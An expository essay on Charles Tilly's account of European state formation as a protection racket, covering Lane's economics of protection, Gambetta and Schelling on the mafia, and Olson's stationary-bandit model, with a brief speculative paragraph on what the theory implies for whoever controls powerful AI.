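# War Making and State Making as a Protection Racket: Charles Tilly's Account of European State Formation and What It Implies for Control of AI

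## Europe before national states, and the question Tilly asked

Charles Tilly (1929–2008) was an American sociologist, political scientist and historian, best known for his studies of popular protest and European state formation. He argued that war and preparation for it were the main cause of state formation, a view political scientists call "bellicist". In his account, rulers took men and money from the people under their control to fight their rivals, and built tax offices, courts and standing armies in the process. He likened this to a protection racket, in which a strongman charges merchants for safety from damage that he himself threatens. Most later work on bellicist theory either builds on Tilly's version or attacks it.

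### Europe in 990 and in 1490

Tilly's longest treatment of the subject starts with Europe in the year 990, which had many rulers but nothing like a modern government. *The Emergence of European States* (2018), an essay on the history blog Merchants and Mechanics, quotes his survey at length. Muslim rulers held most of Iberia and the southern shore of the Mediterranean. A loosely linked Byzantine empire ran from eastern Italy to the far end of the Black Sea, a Danish kingdom held power from the western Baltic to the British Isles, a Saxon emperor claimed the heritage of Charlemagne, and Hugh Capet was king of France. These men lived by conquest, tribute and rent, and none of them regulated daily life across his realm in any lasting way. Their nominal subordinates kept private armies and used them for their own ends.

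Claims to rule also overlapped. The pope and the Byzantine and Holy Roman emperors all claimed most of Italy, while almost every important Italian city governed itself and the surrounding countryside. According to Tilly, regions outside the Muslim lands generally had smaller states where they had more cities. *The Long Run of European State Formation* (Tilly 1993) traces the densest band of cities from Bologna and Pisa across the Alps to Ghent, Bruges and London.

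Five centuries later, larger powers, including the Ottoman Empire, Poland, Muscovy, Spain, France and England, formed a broken ring around the edge of the continent. Their rulers were mostly extending their domains but still lived largely on rents and tribute. Hundreds of principalities, duchies, bishoprics and city-states lay inside the ring, from northern Italy to Flanders, and most could use force only in the area immediately around their capitals. Germany alone had 69 free cities. Merchants and Mechanics puts the number of European states in 1490 at between 80 and 500, depending on what counts as a state, with about 300,000 inhabitants in a typical one. By 1890 there were about 30, with an average of 7.7 million inhabitants.

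Armies in 1490 were mostly made up of mercenaries hired for each campaign, clients of great lords, and citizen militias. France and Burgundy had replaced their urban militias with standing armies, but few other realms had. Even inside the larger states, towns, guilds, churches and regional magnates kept broad immunities and powers of self-government. *The Medieval State* (2025) sorts the most common late medieval polities into kingdoms, principalities, communes and leagues. The kingdom was by far the oldest idea of the four, but great magnates and then lesser lords had taken over public authority inside kingdoms, so a king might keep his historical rights but lose much of the power to use them.

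Kings held such kingdoms together by indirect rule, which meant governing through local magnates who kept power of their own. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, explained that rulers put up with this because their own troops might be enough to hold a small city-state but nothing larger, and no king could pay enough staff to govern ordinary subjects directly. Every European government before the French Revolution therefore relied in some way on men such as the Prussian Junkers or the English justices of the peace, who worked with the government without quite becoming its officials. This was dangerous because a king could not fight a war unless lords brought him their armies, and the same lords could take those armies to his enemies. The Percys and the Dacres, who kept castles and troops along the Scottish border, threatened the English Crown and also shielded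 it from invasion. Before the seventeenth century, Tilly observed, the regency of a child king reliably produced a civil war.

Tilly tied Europe's fragmentation to cities, but the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argues in *Tilly Goes to Church* that the medieval Church fragmented the rule of its enemies, above all the Holy Roman Emperors, and helped states in other regions grow stronger. She describes the mechanism in a shorter version on Broadstreet, also titled *Tilly Goes to Church*. Popes subsidized the emperors' enemies, excommunicated unruly leaders and went to war. Because the emperors were constantly fighting the papacy, they could not stop bishops and princes from gathering judicial, territorial and political power. If she is right, the emperors lost their central authority through constant war, the reverse of what a simple bellicist theory would predict.

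The other complication is England, where much of the government's administration is older than the expensive warfare of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The historian Joseph Strayer, on whom Merchants and Mechanics drew, dated the English and French states to the years between 1100 and 1300. By 1200 England had an Exchequer that checked the accounts of the king's agents, royal courts that heard commoners' disputes, and a Chancery that sent out instructions. Richard I spent only a few months of his ten-year reign in the country, and the government ran without him. The French king at that time drew almost no revenue from outside his own domain around Paris. Strayer counted a government as a state if its institutions outlived the ruler and its inhabitants accepted a final authority and were loyal to it. Tilly used a different test, so part of the disagreement about when states began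 is about what counts as a state.

### What Tilly means by a state

Tilly defines a state as an organization that wields coercion and has clear priority over all other organizations within a substantial territory. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include empires and city-states, so Venice was as much a state as France, and an account of "state formation" has to explain both.

A national state is a narrower category. It governs several adjoining regions and their cities through a centralized, differentiated structure, in which local officials answer to a center and the offices of government are separate from the ruler's household, the churches and other organizations. Unlike the people of a "nation-state", its people need not share a language or an identity, so Britain, with its English, Scots and Welsh, is a national state. By Tilly's dating, national states came to cover almost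 all of Europe only in the nineteenth century, after Napoleon's conquests and the unifications of Germany and Italy.

Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on *legitimate* physical force. In his 1985 essay, Tilly left out legitimacy and required only that officials "more or less successfully claim control" over the main concentrated means of violence. He did so because he thought states slowly created the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate force as their armed forces became unified and permanent. In the early period, users of force formed a continuum from bandits and pirates through tax collectors and regional lords to kings.

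The later version of the theory uses two more terms, coercion and capital. Coercion is action, threatened or actual, that commonly causes loss or damage to people or their possessions, and its chief means is armed force. Capital is tangible mobile resources and enforceable claims on them, such as coin, trade goods and debts owed, and it gathers mainly in cities. Coercion was concentrated in regions where great landlords had private armies, and capital in regions of commercial cities. Some regions had concentrations of both.

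### The double question, and three answers to it

In his 1990 book *Coercion, Capital, and European States, AD 990–1990*, Tilly asked why the kinds of states that prevailed in Europe varied so much over time and from place to place, and why they eventually converged on different variants of the national state. He called this a double question, and the international relations blog Duck of Minerva quotes it in full.

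It is difficult for one theory to answer both halves of the question. If war pushed every ruler toward the same centralized apparatus, the convergence makes sense, but it is hard to explain why Venice, the Dutch Republic and the Holy Roman Empire lasted as long as they did. Local differences in cities and landlords can explain the variety, but not why it disappeared. Tilly worked on the problem for at least fifteen years and changed his answer along the way, so "Tilly's thesis" can mean rather different things depending on which of his texts a critic is using.

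The earliest of the three main texts is *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975), a volume Tilly edited and to which the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan contributed. It gave unusual weight to warfare, coercion and the taking of resources, and the slogan that war made the state and the state made war comes from it. Eighteen years later, Tilly said that he and his colleagues had made two serious errors. They had implicitly treated Prussia, France, Great Britain and a few others as the genuine cases and all other states as failures or deviations. They had also rejected the old accounts in which all states follow a single path, only to unthinkingly substitute a new single path centred on war.

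The essay with the racketeering analogy came next, first as a University of Michigan working paper, *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1982), and then in the 1985 collection *Bringing the State Back In*. In this short, vivid essay, Tilly makes the bald claim that "War makes states". He also distinguishes the ways rulers use organized violence and asks who profits from each. He still relies partly on a single path of state formation, sketching one idealized sequence from war to taxation to administration, with national variations around it.

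Tilly tried to repair his earlier account in his 1990 book. He still argued that war drove rulers to look for means, but now what they built depended on whether they had coercion, capital or some mixture within reach. He grouped the results into three paths toward the national state. In his 1993 retrospective he called the method an analysis of "ordered paths", meaning that different histories are different combinations of the same few variables. He wanted an explanation that gave Genoa, Portugal and the Ottoman Empire the same standing as Prussia. The publisher's summary of the paperback, *Coercion, Capital and European States, A.D. 990–1992* (1993), presents the book as an attack on earlier theories for assuming that states developed along a single path and for neglecting the many kinds of state that were once viable.

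A case in which prolonged war left a weak or divided state is strong evidence against the 1975 slogan, but weaker evidence against the 1990 model, in which the outcome depends on the resources a ruler could draw on. Duck of Minerva makes a related point, that one common reading of Tilly is plausible for his early work but wrong for the 1990 book. However, a theory with more variables can be made to fit more awkward cases after the fact, so testing the 1990 model requires independent measures of coercion and capital.

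In an early review, *A Millennium of European State Formation*, Stuurman ranked the book with Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, a classic of comparative history. A Cambridge volume to which Kaspersen (2017) contributed, *Does War Make States?*, is devoted to Tilly's historical sociology. Quantitative studies have separately tested the link between war and taxation.

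### Three pictures of the state that Tilly rejected

The 1985 essay opens with a comparison that the 1982 working paper lacks. Tilly proposed seeing war makers and state makers as coercive, self-seeking entrepreneurs, and said this view fit the European facts far better than the three main alternatives he named.

One alternative to Tilly's account is the social contract, in which people agree, or can be taken to have agreed, to obey a government in return for order. Another is an open market, in which the operators of armies and states offer their services to willing consumers. The third is a society whose shared norms and expectations produce a certain kind of government. All three start with the governed, who consent to the government, buy its services, or hold the values it expresses. Tilly instead starts with armed men and considers the population's wishes mainly when people resist these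 men.

Tilly's claim is about how states arose in "the European experience of the past few centuries", so it does not refute philosophers who use an imaginary contract to judge whether a government deserves obedience. He denied that authority rests only or ultimately on the threat of violence, and he allowed that people may decide that a government's other services outweigh the drawbacks of its monopoly of force. Vigorous popular resistance also forced rulers to bargain and to concede rights and representative institutions, but those bargains came after the coercion had begun and were between unequal parties.

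Tilly did not refute the rival accounts one by one, and he wrote that his own argument came with few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". The essay does cite figures on French public debt and British taxes, and it grew out of his historical work on Western Europe, especially on the French state after 1600. But he offered it as a simplified theory to be tested later. Although the 1985 essay has become famous, citing it is not by itself evidence that war built any particular state.

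Tilly was equally definite that nobody planned the outcome. Rulers fought to check or overcome their competitors and to enjoy the advantages of power in a secure or growing territory. To fight better, they looked for capital. In the short run they could conquer it, sell their own assets, or squeeze and dispossess those who had it. In the long run they had to come to terms with lenders and impose regular taxes. They did not intend to create national states and did not ordinarily foresee them. The word "entrepreneur" can mislead here, because rulers pursued their own aims deliberately but produced the state as a by-product.

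Given that claim, the lack of any royal plan for a national state does not count against the theory, and a ruler's good or bad motives do not determine what his efforts will produce. Something other than design must also explain the convergence of the nineteenth century. Tilly proposed competition between states. Before the twentieth century, a state that failed to put considerable effort into war was likely to disappear.

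### From Europe to other cases

When Tilly wrote, he was worried about the growing destructiveness of war, great powers' supply of arms and military organization to poor countries, and the role of soldiers in those countries' politics. But he refused to predict those countries' future from Europe's past. European rulers had built their armies through long struggles with their own subjects, and the resulting agreements made them vulnerable to courts, assemblies and the withdrawal of credit. Many newer states got their armies from abroad without such struggles, so their military men faced far fewer constraints.

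Tilly wrote nothing about AI, so applying his account to it requires inference. One question is what the account implies for a company, a government or a faction within one that gains control of AI powerful enough to overcome its rivals. European rulers had to bargain because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and lenders, and such an actor might need fewer of all three. Another question is whether a protector who helped create a danger can have any rightful claim to rule the people he protects from it.

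## What separates a protection racket from legitimate protection

The word "protection" can refer to the comforting shelter of a powerful friend, a large insurance policy or a sturdy roof, or to a strongman's racket. Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who "produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". Someone who "provides a needed shield but has little control over the danger's appearance" is a legitimate protector, especially if his price is no higher than his competitors'. Tilly considers the best offer to be reliable, low-priced protection against both local racketeers and outside marauders.

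Tilly then defined a racketeer more briefly, as someone who creates a threat and charges for reducing it, and applied the definition to governments. He wrote that a government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it protects its citizens from are imaginary or result from its own activities. He argued that governments often provoke or invent threats of foreign war, and that their own repression and taxation are often the largest current danger to their citizens' livelihoods.

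### Four questions about any protector

In his 1982 working paper, Tilly explained that the sense we give the word depends mainly on how we judge the "reality and externality of the threat". "Externality" here means that the danger comes from somewhere other than the protector. His definition of a legitimate protector adds the price. He took up compulsion later, when he criticized the economic historian Frederic Lane for brushing aside the objection that taxpayers are parties to a forced sale. Lane had replied that a "customer" could always refuse to pay and take the consequences. Together these passages suggest four questions to ask about any protector:

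1. Is the threat real?
2. How far does the protector control whether it appears?
3. How does his price compare with his costs and with what competitors charge?
4. Can the client refuse?

Tilly called the difference between the two kinds of protection "a matter of degree", and his own examples blur the line. A hell-and-damnation priest, who did not make hell and cannot show that it exists, collects contributions only to the extent that his parishioners believe his predictions about what awaits infidels. Gangsters' income also depends partly on belief. *The Market for Extortions* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2001) models competing extortion gangs, with Russia in the 1990s as its main example. The amount a business will pay depends on how much crime it expects, so all the gangs gain from exaggerating the danger. Russian press stories about brutal, all-powerful bandits helped them do so.

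Tilly's other example is the neighborhood mobster, who may be a brothel's best guarantee against police interference. Police raids are a real danger, and the mobster does not cause them. If he charges a moderate price and lets the owner decline, he is a legitimate protector in Tilly's sense, which does not depend on whether the business is lawful. But the same man may also collect from a grocer across the street who has nothing to fear except him. The questions therefore have to be asked about each client separately, because the answers can differ between clients of the same protector. The same is true of states. Tilly noted that where a population is divided into hostile classes and the state favors some of them, a ruler who removes his internal rivals reduces the protection that the other classes receive.

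An insurer is close to the legitimate end. Houses would still burn down without fire insurance, and a homeowner can compare premiums and usually go without cover. The fit is not perfect, since advertisements may play on people's fears, and a mortgage lender or the law may require a policy. But compulsion alone does not make a racket. Companies that sell compulsory motor insurance, for example, do not cause the crashes, and they still compete on price.

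A king at war is harder to classify. In 1522, after losing the Italian duchy of Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent to intensify his war against the emperor Charles V. Two years later an imperial army invaded Provence. The threat to people there was real, and they needed the king's soldiers to repel it. But Francis had helped cause it by fighting for Milan. His subjects had to pay for the war, and no rival king was offering to defend Provence for less. By Tilly's definition Francis was at least partly a racketeer. The extent depends on whether Charles, who ruled lands on several sides of France, would have attacked even if Francis had not fought for Milan.

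### Extortion, private protection and monopoly

In plain extortion, a gang takes money for leaving its victim alone and provides no other service. Russian businesses called a protection deal a *krysha*, or "roof". Under a minimal krysha, the criminals merely refrained from robbing the client themselves. A more advanced one also kept other criminals away. Mehlum and colleagues put both parts into one price, which in slightly simplified notation is

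X = S + θpH

Here X is what the client pays, S is what the gang could steal from him now, p is the chance that another gang will come later, H is the harm it would do, and θ is the length of the future relative to the present. Suppose S is 10, p is one half, H is 20 and θ is 1. The client then pays 20. Half of that stops the gang from stealing from him, and half buys protection from others. If there are no other gangs, p is zero and the whole payment is extortion. Tilly's short definition does not distinguish these cases, because a man who charges people for not beating them is also reducing a threat that he created. His longer definition, which requires a shield, fits the advanced krysha better.

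Even the part of the price that pays for real protection depends on violence by gangs. In the model, a gang earns more when other gangs become more violent, because its clients will pay more to be guarded from them. Profits can even rise at first as more gangs enter the business. If the future counts as much as the present, this happens whenever the damage a gang does on arrival is worth more than what it can steal. Each gang protects its clients from dangers that other gangs create, so the gangs as a group create all the dangers they protect against. One could say much the same of European kings who defended their subjects against other kings.

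The model also exposes a weakness in Tilly's remark about competitors' prices. In an ordinary market, a customer who finds the price too high can go to another seller. But a shopkeeper who pays a gang is paying it to keep other sellers of protection away, so their prices are a poor guide to whether the gang is overcharging him. The cost of providing the protection is a better guide.

Some clients want the protection they pay for. In *Mafia*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta (2000) observed that southern Italians had for centuries failed to cooperate when it would have benefited everyone, competed in harmful ways, and avoided competition that could have helped them all. A buyer and a seller who trust neither each other nor the courts have a reason to pay a third man they both fear. Gambetta saw the Sicilian Mafia as an industry that sells this protection. *Organized crime* (2006), a post on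 the blog The Iron Cage, reports his finding that the mafia developed most in prosperous areas with fast-growing markets, where there was something to protect, and not in the poorest or most rural areas. In one town's wholesale markets, mafiosi oversaw transactions, set prices, ran auctions, guaranteed quality and enforced promises.

If Gambetta is right, a state can resemble the mafia and still provide real protection. The mafiosi did not create the distrust that brought them customers, so at first they look rather like legitimate protectors. But Gambetta also pointed out that they have a reason to let some deals go bad, because people who learned to trust one another would no longer need them. A protector can therefore start by guarding against a danger he did not create and later help prolong it.

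A satisfied client may also gain at someone else's expense. A reviewer of Gambetta's book in The Independent was disturbed to find that Sicilians see the mafia as putting things in order even though it holds back the economy by suppressing competition. Tilly's two definitions don't cover a trader whom the mafia shuts out of a market, because he is not its client. Under those definitions, a protector would count as legitimate even if his service was to ruin his client's rivals.

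Gambetta thought the parallel between mafia and state had clear limits. *Should We Love or Loathe the Mafia?*, a libertarian review of his book in Mises Daily, quotes him describing the mafia as many firms that serve private customers at varying prices. A modern state is a single organization that claims to protect everyone in its territory under general rules. On this evidence, the mafia looks more like the many lords who once sold protection in Europe than the national states that replaced them.

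The economist Stergios Skaperdas considers protection the defining economic activity of organized crime, even when a gang spends most of its time on drugs, gambling or construction. Thomas Schelling's *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (1976) instead defines organized crime as a monopoly maintained through extortion. A man who scares rival restaurants out of business so he can run his own chain is a criminal monopolist, but if he lets them stay open and takes a share of their profits, he is an extortionist and wants them to prosper. Monopoly and extortion often go together because an extortionist has to keep other extortionists away from his victims. Racketeers therefore provide some real protection, partly because they are guarding their own income.

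Monopoly and racketeering are different. A monopolist may overcharge for protection against a real danger it did not create, and a petty thug with many competitors can still be a racketeer. Monopoly is also not always worse for the public. In *Crime and Economics*, Schelling described a hijacker tempted to kill a truck driver to eliminate a witness. The killing would bring public outrage and more police activity down on other criminals, so a large criminal organization would have a reason to forbid it. Schelling did not think this argument decisive, but it means that breaking up a racket could expose its victims to more violence.

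He also distinguished rackets from black-market monopolies such as illegal gambling, which depend on a law that keeps out honest competitors and is at least partly enforced. Tilly's brothel is a business of this kind, because the law creates the danger that the mobster shields it from. A policeman who took money not to raid it would be closer to Tilly's racketeer than the mobster is.

### Three claims the analogy can make

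Someone who calls states protection rackets may mean that states behave like rackets, that they began as rackets, or that they are no better than rackets. Each claim needs different evidence, and Tilly did not make all three.

Tilly made a qualified claim that governments' protection "often qualifies as racketeering" and that "many" governments operate in essentially the same ways as racketeers. *Organised Crime, State, and the Legitimate Monopoly of Violence* reads him as noting that many of the things states do are not very different from what we call organized crime. One can test this claim on a current government by looking at which threats it has provoked or invented and what it has charged for dealing with them.

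Tilly placed bandits and kings on one continuum and wrote that coercive exploitation played a large part in creating the European states. States at war commissioned privateers, hired former bandits to raid their enemies and encouraged regular troops to take booty. When the wars ended, many of the soldiers became bandits and many of the ships turned to piracy. This is evidence that rulers and outlaws used the same methods and often the same men, but it does not show that every early ruler created the danger from which he offered protection. A lord who sheltered villagers from raiders he had nothing to do with was using force for profit, but he was not a racketeer by Tilly's definition.

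Tilly compared states to protection rackets without claiming that they are no better. He urged the analogy "without branding all generals and statesmen as murderers or thieves", and he described war making and state making as protection rackets "with the advantage of legitimacy". He also wrote that states eventually came to use violence on a larger scale than others did, more effectively and efficiently, and with wider assent from their subjects and readier cooperation from neighboring authorities. Wider assent counts in a state's favor, but larger scale may not. A government that began as a racket can stop being one, so its origins do not settle how good its protection is now. Whether it has any right to rule is a separate question.

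### Is the definition too wide?

A government isn't a racket merely because it adds to some danger, since every government does. Even an army raised purely for defense can alarm neighboring states, and any tax reduces somebody's livelihood. If we called every such government a racket, the word would no longer distinguish a warlord from a cautious republic.

Tilly's phrase "to the extent that" suggests treating racketeering as a matter of degree, by asking how much of the danger the protector adds and how his price compares with the cost of dealing with the rest. Suppose that a population would lose 100 a year to outsiders if it had no ruler. Its king starts a foreign war that raises the expected loss to 160, fields an army that cuts it to 40, and collects 50 in taxes. He can claim to have saved his subjects 120 for a price of 50. But 60 of that saving only cancels the danger he added, so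 after taxes they are 10 better off than with no ruler. A king who stayed out of the war, cut the original loss from 100 to 25 and charged 30 would leave them 45 better off. Both kings provide some real protection, but the first created more than a third of the danger his subjects faced. If his war had added 75 instead of 60 and his army had still prevented losses of 120, they would have been worse off than with no ruler.

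The definition can separate governments by degree, even though nearly all of them fit it to some extent. Applying it to a real case is much harder, because nobody can observe how large the danger would have been if the ruler had acted differently. A king can always say that the neighbors would have attacked anyway, and sometimes he will be right. He also usually knows more about the neighbors than his subjects do, and he has a reason to overstate the threat.

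Whether the client can refuse is less helpful for comparing governments, since they all compel people to pay taxes, though they still differ in degree. A shopkeeper who pays a gang has nowhere official to complain, but Tilly observed that European states developed courts and representative assemblies through which the people they protected could call for the protection they were due.

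## The economics of selling protection

Whether a protector overcharges depends on what the protection costs him and who keeps the difference between that cost and the price. Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice, studied both questions by treating governments as businesses that sell protection. In *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, Lane (1958) argued that this business is unusual because competition between sellers makes the product more expensive.

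### Why violence favors monopoly

Competition between bakers lowers the price of bread, but competition between armed lords raises the price of protection. Two lords on the same road each need soldiers to fight the other as well as to stop robbers, and travelers pay for all of them. Suppose an army costing 50 can guard a province against every outsider. If two lords each keep such an army to hold half the province against the other, the inhabitants pay 100 and are no safer. If one lord then wins, he can disband half the soldiers and either cut taxes or keep the savings.

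Lane also thought that the production of violence had large economies of scale, so a big force cost less for each village it guarded. He therefore considered protection a natural monopoly, a market that one seller can supply more cheaply than several. He believed the territory of this monopoly grew or shrank with changes in weapons and transport. In much of medieval Europe, a ruler who governed more than one province faced disadvantages of scale. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly hold even one province unless its army was strong enough to conquer a national kingdom. Protection cost more during such transitions, while rulers fought to establish monopolies of the new size.

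He suggested that in the age of atomic weapons there was perhaps no natural monopoly smaller than the whole world. So far, however, several nuclear powers have coexisted for decades, partly because their weapons are better for deterring conquest than for carrying it out. A more destructive weapon does not necessarily enlarge the territory that one ruler can hold.

### Tribute and protection rent

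Tilly illustrated Lane's model with the example of a prince who needs 50 million pounds to hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects, but collects 75 million in taxes. The remaining 25 million is his tribute, Lane's word for the profit that a monopoly of force brings its owner. Edward Ames and Richard Rapp, who adapted the model, called this profit extortion.

One of the prince's merchants pays 10 pounds of those taxes and gets secure access to world markets. His foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 pounds each. If they all sell at the same price and their other costs are equal, he makes 5 pounds more than each of them. That difference is his protection rent, and he earns it even though the prince overcharges him. A third of the prince's revenue is tribute, so if everyone contributes in proportion, about 3.33 of the merchant's 10 pounds is tribute, and he would rather pay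 only the other 6.67.

A ruler can increase the protection rent by making trade more dangerous for foreigners, because the rent depends on what competitors pay for protection. Lane allowed for governments that deliberately attacked their merchants' rivals. Tilly compared this to labor racketeering, in which a shipowner pays a union boss to prevent trouble on the docks. The boss collects tribute, and the shipowner gains because longshoremen still strike against his competitors.

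Lane used tribute and protection rent to divide the history of capitalism into four stages. The first was a period of anarchy and plunder. In the second, tribute takers fought to create exclusive territories. In the third, merchants and landlords began to gain more from protection rents than rulers did from tribute. In the fourth, which is fairly recent, new technology became a larger source of profit than protection rents. The economic historians Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas placed the start of sustained growth in the second and third stages, when rulers established property rights that let people keep much of the return on their own innovations. Tilly found this useful but pointed out that these rights mainly protected capital.

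### Who owns the protector

A government's managers behave differently depending on who effectively owns it. Lane considered three kinds of owner, and Tilly added a fourth, the dominant class.

| Owner | Costs | Tribute | Protection rent | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens in general | Kept low | Kept low | As high as possible | Jeffersonian democracy |
| A self-interested monarch | Set wherever tribute is greatest | As high as possible | Of no interest | Petty despotism |
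| The managers themselves | Kept high, through their own wages | As high as possible above those costs | Of no interest | Military junta |
| A dominant class | Not specified by Tilly | As high as possible, for the class | Adjusted to suit the class | A government subordinate to that class |

A government can take a great deal from its subjects without showing a profit. Suppose officers overthrow the prince, keep collecting 75 million, and raise their own pay until spending is also 75 million. Their accounts show no tribute, but the population is paying as much as before for protection that could still be provided for 50 million. The real tribute is the difference between taxes and the lowest cost of providing the protection, and outsiders seldom know that cost.

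Tilly thought his fourth category would help settle arguments about whether a given government was independent or served a ruling class. A subordinate government would adjust its protection to the commercial interests of that class, while an autonomous one would increase its own size and its managers' wages, regardless of whose trade it protected. He called the first category, in which citizens are the real owners, a "distant ideal." Ownership would presumably matter as much for an AI system that provided protection.

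### A sale that the buyer cannot refuse

Lane answered the objection that protection is a forced sale in a long footnote, where he argued that force is a matter of degree. A household that depends on a single water supplier, or a patient with only one hospital within reach, also has to pay what the seller asks. Many taxpayers also had alternatives. People in Ptolemaic and Roman Egypt fled into the desert, serfs ran away to towns where they could hide for a year and a day, and smuggling kept a king from charging as high a salt tax on his frontiers as in the center of his kingdom.

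These examples support part of Lane's case. Rulers did face limits on what they could charge, much as an ordinary monopolist does. But unlike a water company, which does not cause thirst, a tax collector himself threatens the punishment that people pay to avoid. A voluntary purchase is evidence that the buyer values the product more than the money, but the prince's subjects were forced to pay, so their 75 million does not show that his protection was worth that much to them.

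Lane's definition of plunder makes the difficulty worse. He used the word only for exactions so large that the payer could not keep paying them and maintain his production. He was inclined to count anything below that limit as payment for protection, even if the collector used violence and charged more than his necessary costs. By that definition, a gang that leaves a shopkeeper just enough to stay in business is selling him protection.

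Tilly criticized Lane for treating every taxpayer as a customer to make government fit the standard economic theory of the firm. He also objected that Lane neglected the difference between the cost of producing violence in general and the cost of protecting customers with it. The prince's 50 million includes the cost of keeping his own subjects in line. If that cost is 20 million, the subjects pay 75 million for foreign defense that costs 30 million, and part of the rest pays for the force that makes them pay. Tilly still kept Lane's distinction between tribute and protection rent, which does not depend on calling taxes a purchase.

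### Roving and stationary bandits

The American economist Mancur Olson asked why a ruler whom nobody can resist would leave his subjects anything. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, described finding an answer while reading about 1920s China. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most of his subjects apparently much preferred Feng to roving bandits. This seemed odd to Olson, since Feng robbed them continuously and roving bandits soon left.

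A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because whatever he spares will go to the next gang. His victims then have little reason to plant crops or build up herds, and before long there is not much to steal. A stationary bandit stays in one place and can take from the same villagers every year. He gains when they produce more, so he takes only part of their income, protects them from other robbers and forbids people to kill or maim them. Olson called this stake in the output of a whole territory an "encompassing interest".

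Like Tilly, Olson doubted that large societies had ever established order through a social contract. Voluntary agreement could keep the peace in a band of 50 or 100 people, because each family received a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, someone who helps establish order bears the full burden of his effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit. Olson concluded that governments of large populations normally arose from the self-interest of those who could organize the most violence.

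Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state" because it suggests a wolf hunting elk. He thought a stationary bandit was more like a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water. But a rancher keeps cattle for his own profit, and Olson accepted that the same self-interest that leads a bandit to settle down and provide order also leads him to extract the largest surplus he can.

### How much the ruler takes

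McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, an article first published in 1996, gave the argument a mathematical form. A simple case conveys the main idea. Suppose that a territory's income would be 100 without taxes, and that people produce less as the tax rate t rises:

income = 100(1 − t)

revenue = 100t(1 − t)

At a tax rate of 20 percent, income is 80 and the ruler collects 16. At 80 percent, income is 20 and he again collects 16. His revenue is highest at 50 percent, where income is 50 and he collects 25. A ruler who lives only on taxes will choose that rate, because a higher one would reduce output so much that he would lose money too.

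Now suppose that a group rules the territory, gives all the tax revenue to itself, and also earns 40 percent of market income. It receives

100(1 − t)[t + 0.4(1 − t)]

The first term in the square brackets accounts for tax revenue, and the second for the group's own earnings after tax. The total is highest when t is one sixth, or about 17 percent. Income is then about 83, of which the group gets roughly 42. If the group chose 50 percent, income would fall to 50 and the group would get only 35. Because taxes that reduce output also reduce the group's own earnings, it sets a much lower rate than the ruler who has no such earnings.

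The group's restraint has limits. With no taxes, it would get 40 and everyone else would get 60. At its preferred rate, it gets less than 2 more than that, and everyone else gets over 18 less. But a group that earned at least half of market income in this example would not tax the others for its own benefit. McGuire and Olson proved more generally that a majority with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself.

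This example leaves out public goods such as roads, courts and defense, which Olson included in his fuller account. An autocrat who takes a third of any increase in income will spend on public goods only until the last unit he spends raises income by three units. The population would benefit from any spending that raised income by more than it cost. The autocrat therefore provides some public goods, but fewer than would be best for his subjects. Even minimal order can still be an enormous gain over violent anarchy.

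Small groups with influence over a government can be more destructive than an autocrat. A lobby whose members earn 1 percent of national income bears only about 1 percent of any loss it causes, so it has a reason to keep taking until each dollar it gains costs society a hundred. Olson therefore did not claim that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships.

### What removes the ruler's restraint

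A stationary bandit spares property only because he expects to tax it later. Suppose a ruler can seize a mill worth 100, or leave it alone and collect 5 a year in tax. If he stays 30 years, he will collect 150, ignoring interest. If he expects to stay only 10 years, he will collect 50, so he does better to seize the mill now.

An insecure hold on power has the same effect as a short time horizon. If the ruler collects this year's tax and then faces a 10 percent chance each year of losing the territory, his expected total from the mill is 5 divided by 0.1, which is again 50. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the total is 250 and he leaves the mill alone. Olson wrote that an autocrat with no reason to consider the future becomes a roving bandit. Such a ruler will also repudiate his debts and print money that he can spend before prices rise.

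Even a patient ruler has trouble convincing his subjects that he will not confiscate their property. No judge can hold an absolute ruler to his promises, and his successor may be less patient. Subjects who fear confiscation invest less, which lowers both their income and his tax revenue. Olson thought subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". The same problem helps explain hereditary succession. A king's son is very unlikely to be the most talented candidate, but a king who cares about his heir has a reason to look beyond his own lifetime, and an agreed heir makes a fight over the throne less likely.

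A king who may lose a border district to war next summer has a reason to plunder it this year, even if the rest of his kingdom is secure. Olson observed that the advantages of stationary over roving banditry are greatest where there are natural, defensible frontiers. The wars that, in Tilly's account, made rulers build tax offices could therefore also make them plunder the places they were fighting over.

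A long horizon may make a ruler gentler with his own subjects, but it may also make him more dangerous to his neighbors. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, pointed out that a ruler who wins territory by fighting gains its revenue for years to come, and that the loser may disappear altogether. The more two rulers care about the future, the more they therefore have to gain from defeating each other.

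### Can a ruler be worse than anarchy?

In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (2001) disputed Olson's belief that an autocrat's subjects, however heavily taxed, are better off than they would be under anarchy. In their model, rulers who extort taxes for their own ends can leave both output and popular welfare lower than they would be under anarchy or organized banditry. Even protection can reduce people's welfare there, once the ruler has changed his taxes.

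Protection could do harm. Suppose a farmer grows 100 sacks of grain and loses 40 to bandits. A ruler then drives the bandits away, and the farmer grows 120 sacks, but the ruler takes 72, leaving the farmer with 48 sacks instead of 60. Moselle and Polak also argued that such rulers choose the public goods that bring in revenue, which may not be the ones that help their subjects. In a 2005 version of the paper, they concluded that even a weak state, still in transition from banditry, can be harmful, and that a corrupt one that makes side deals with bandits is especially bad.

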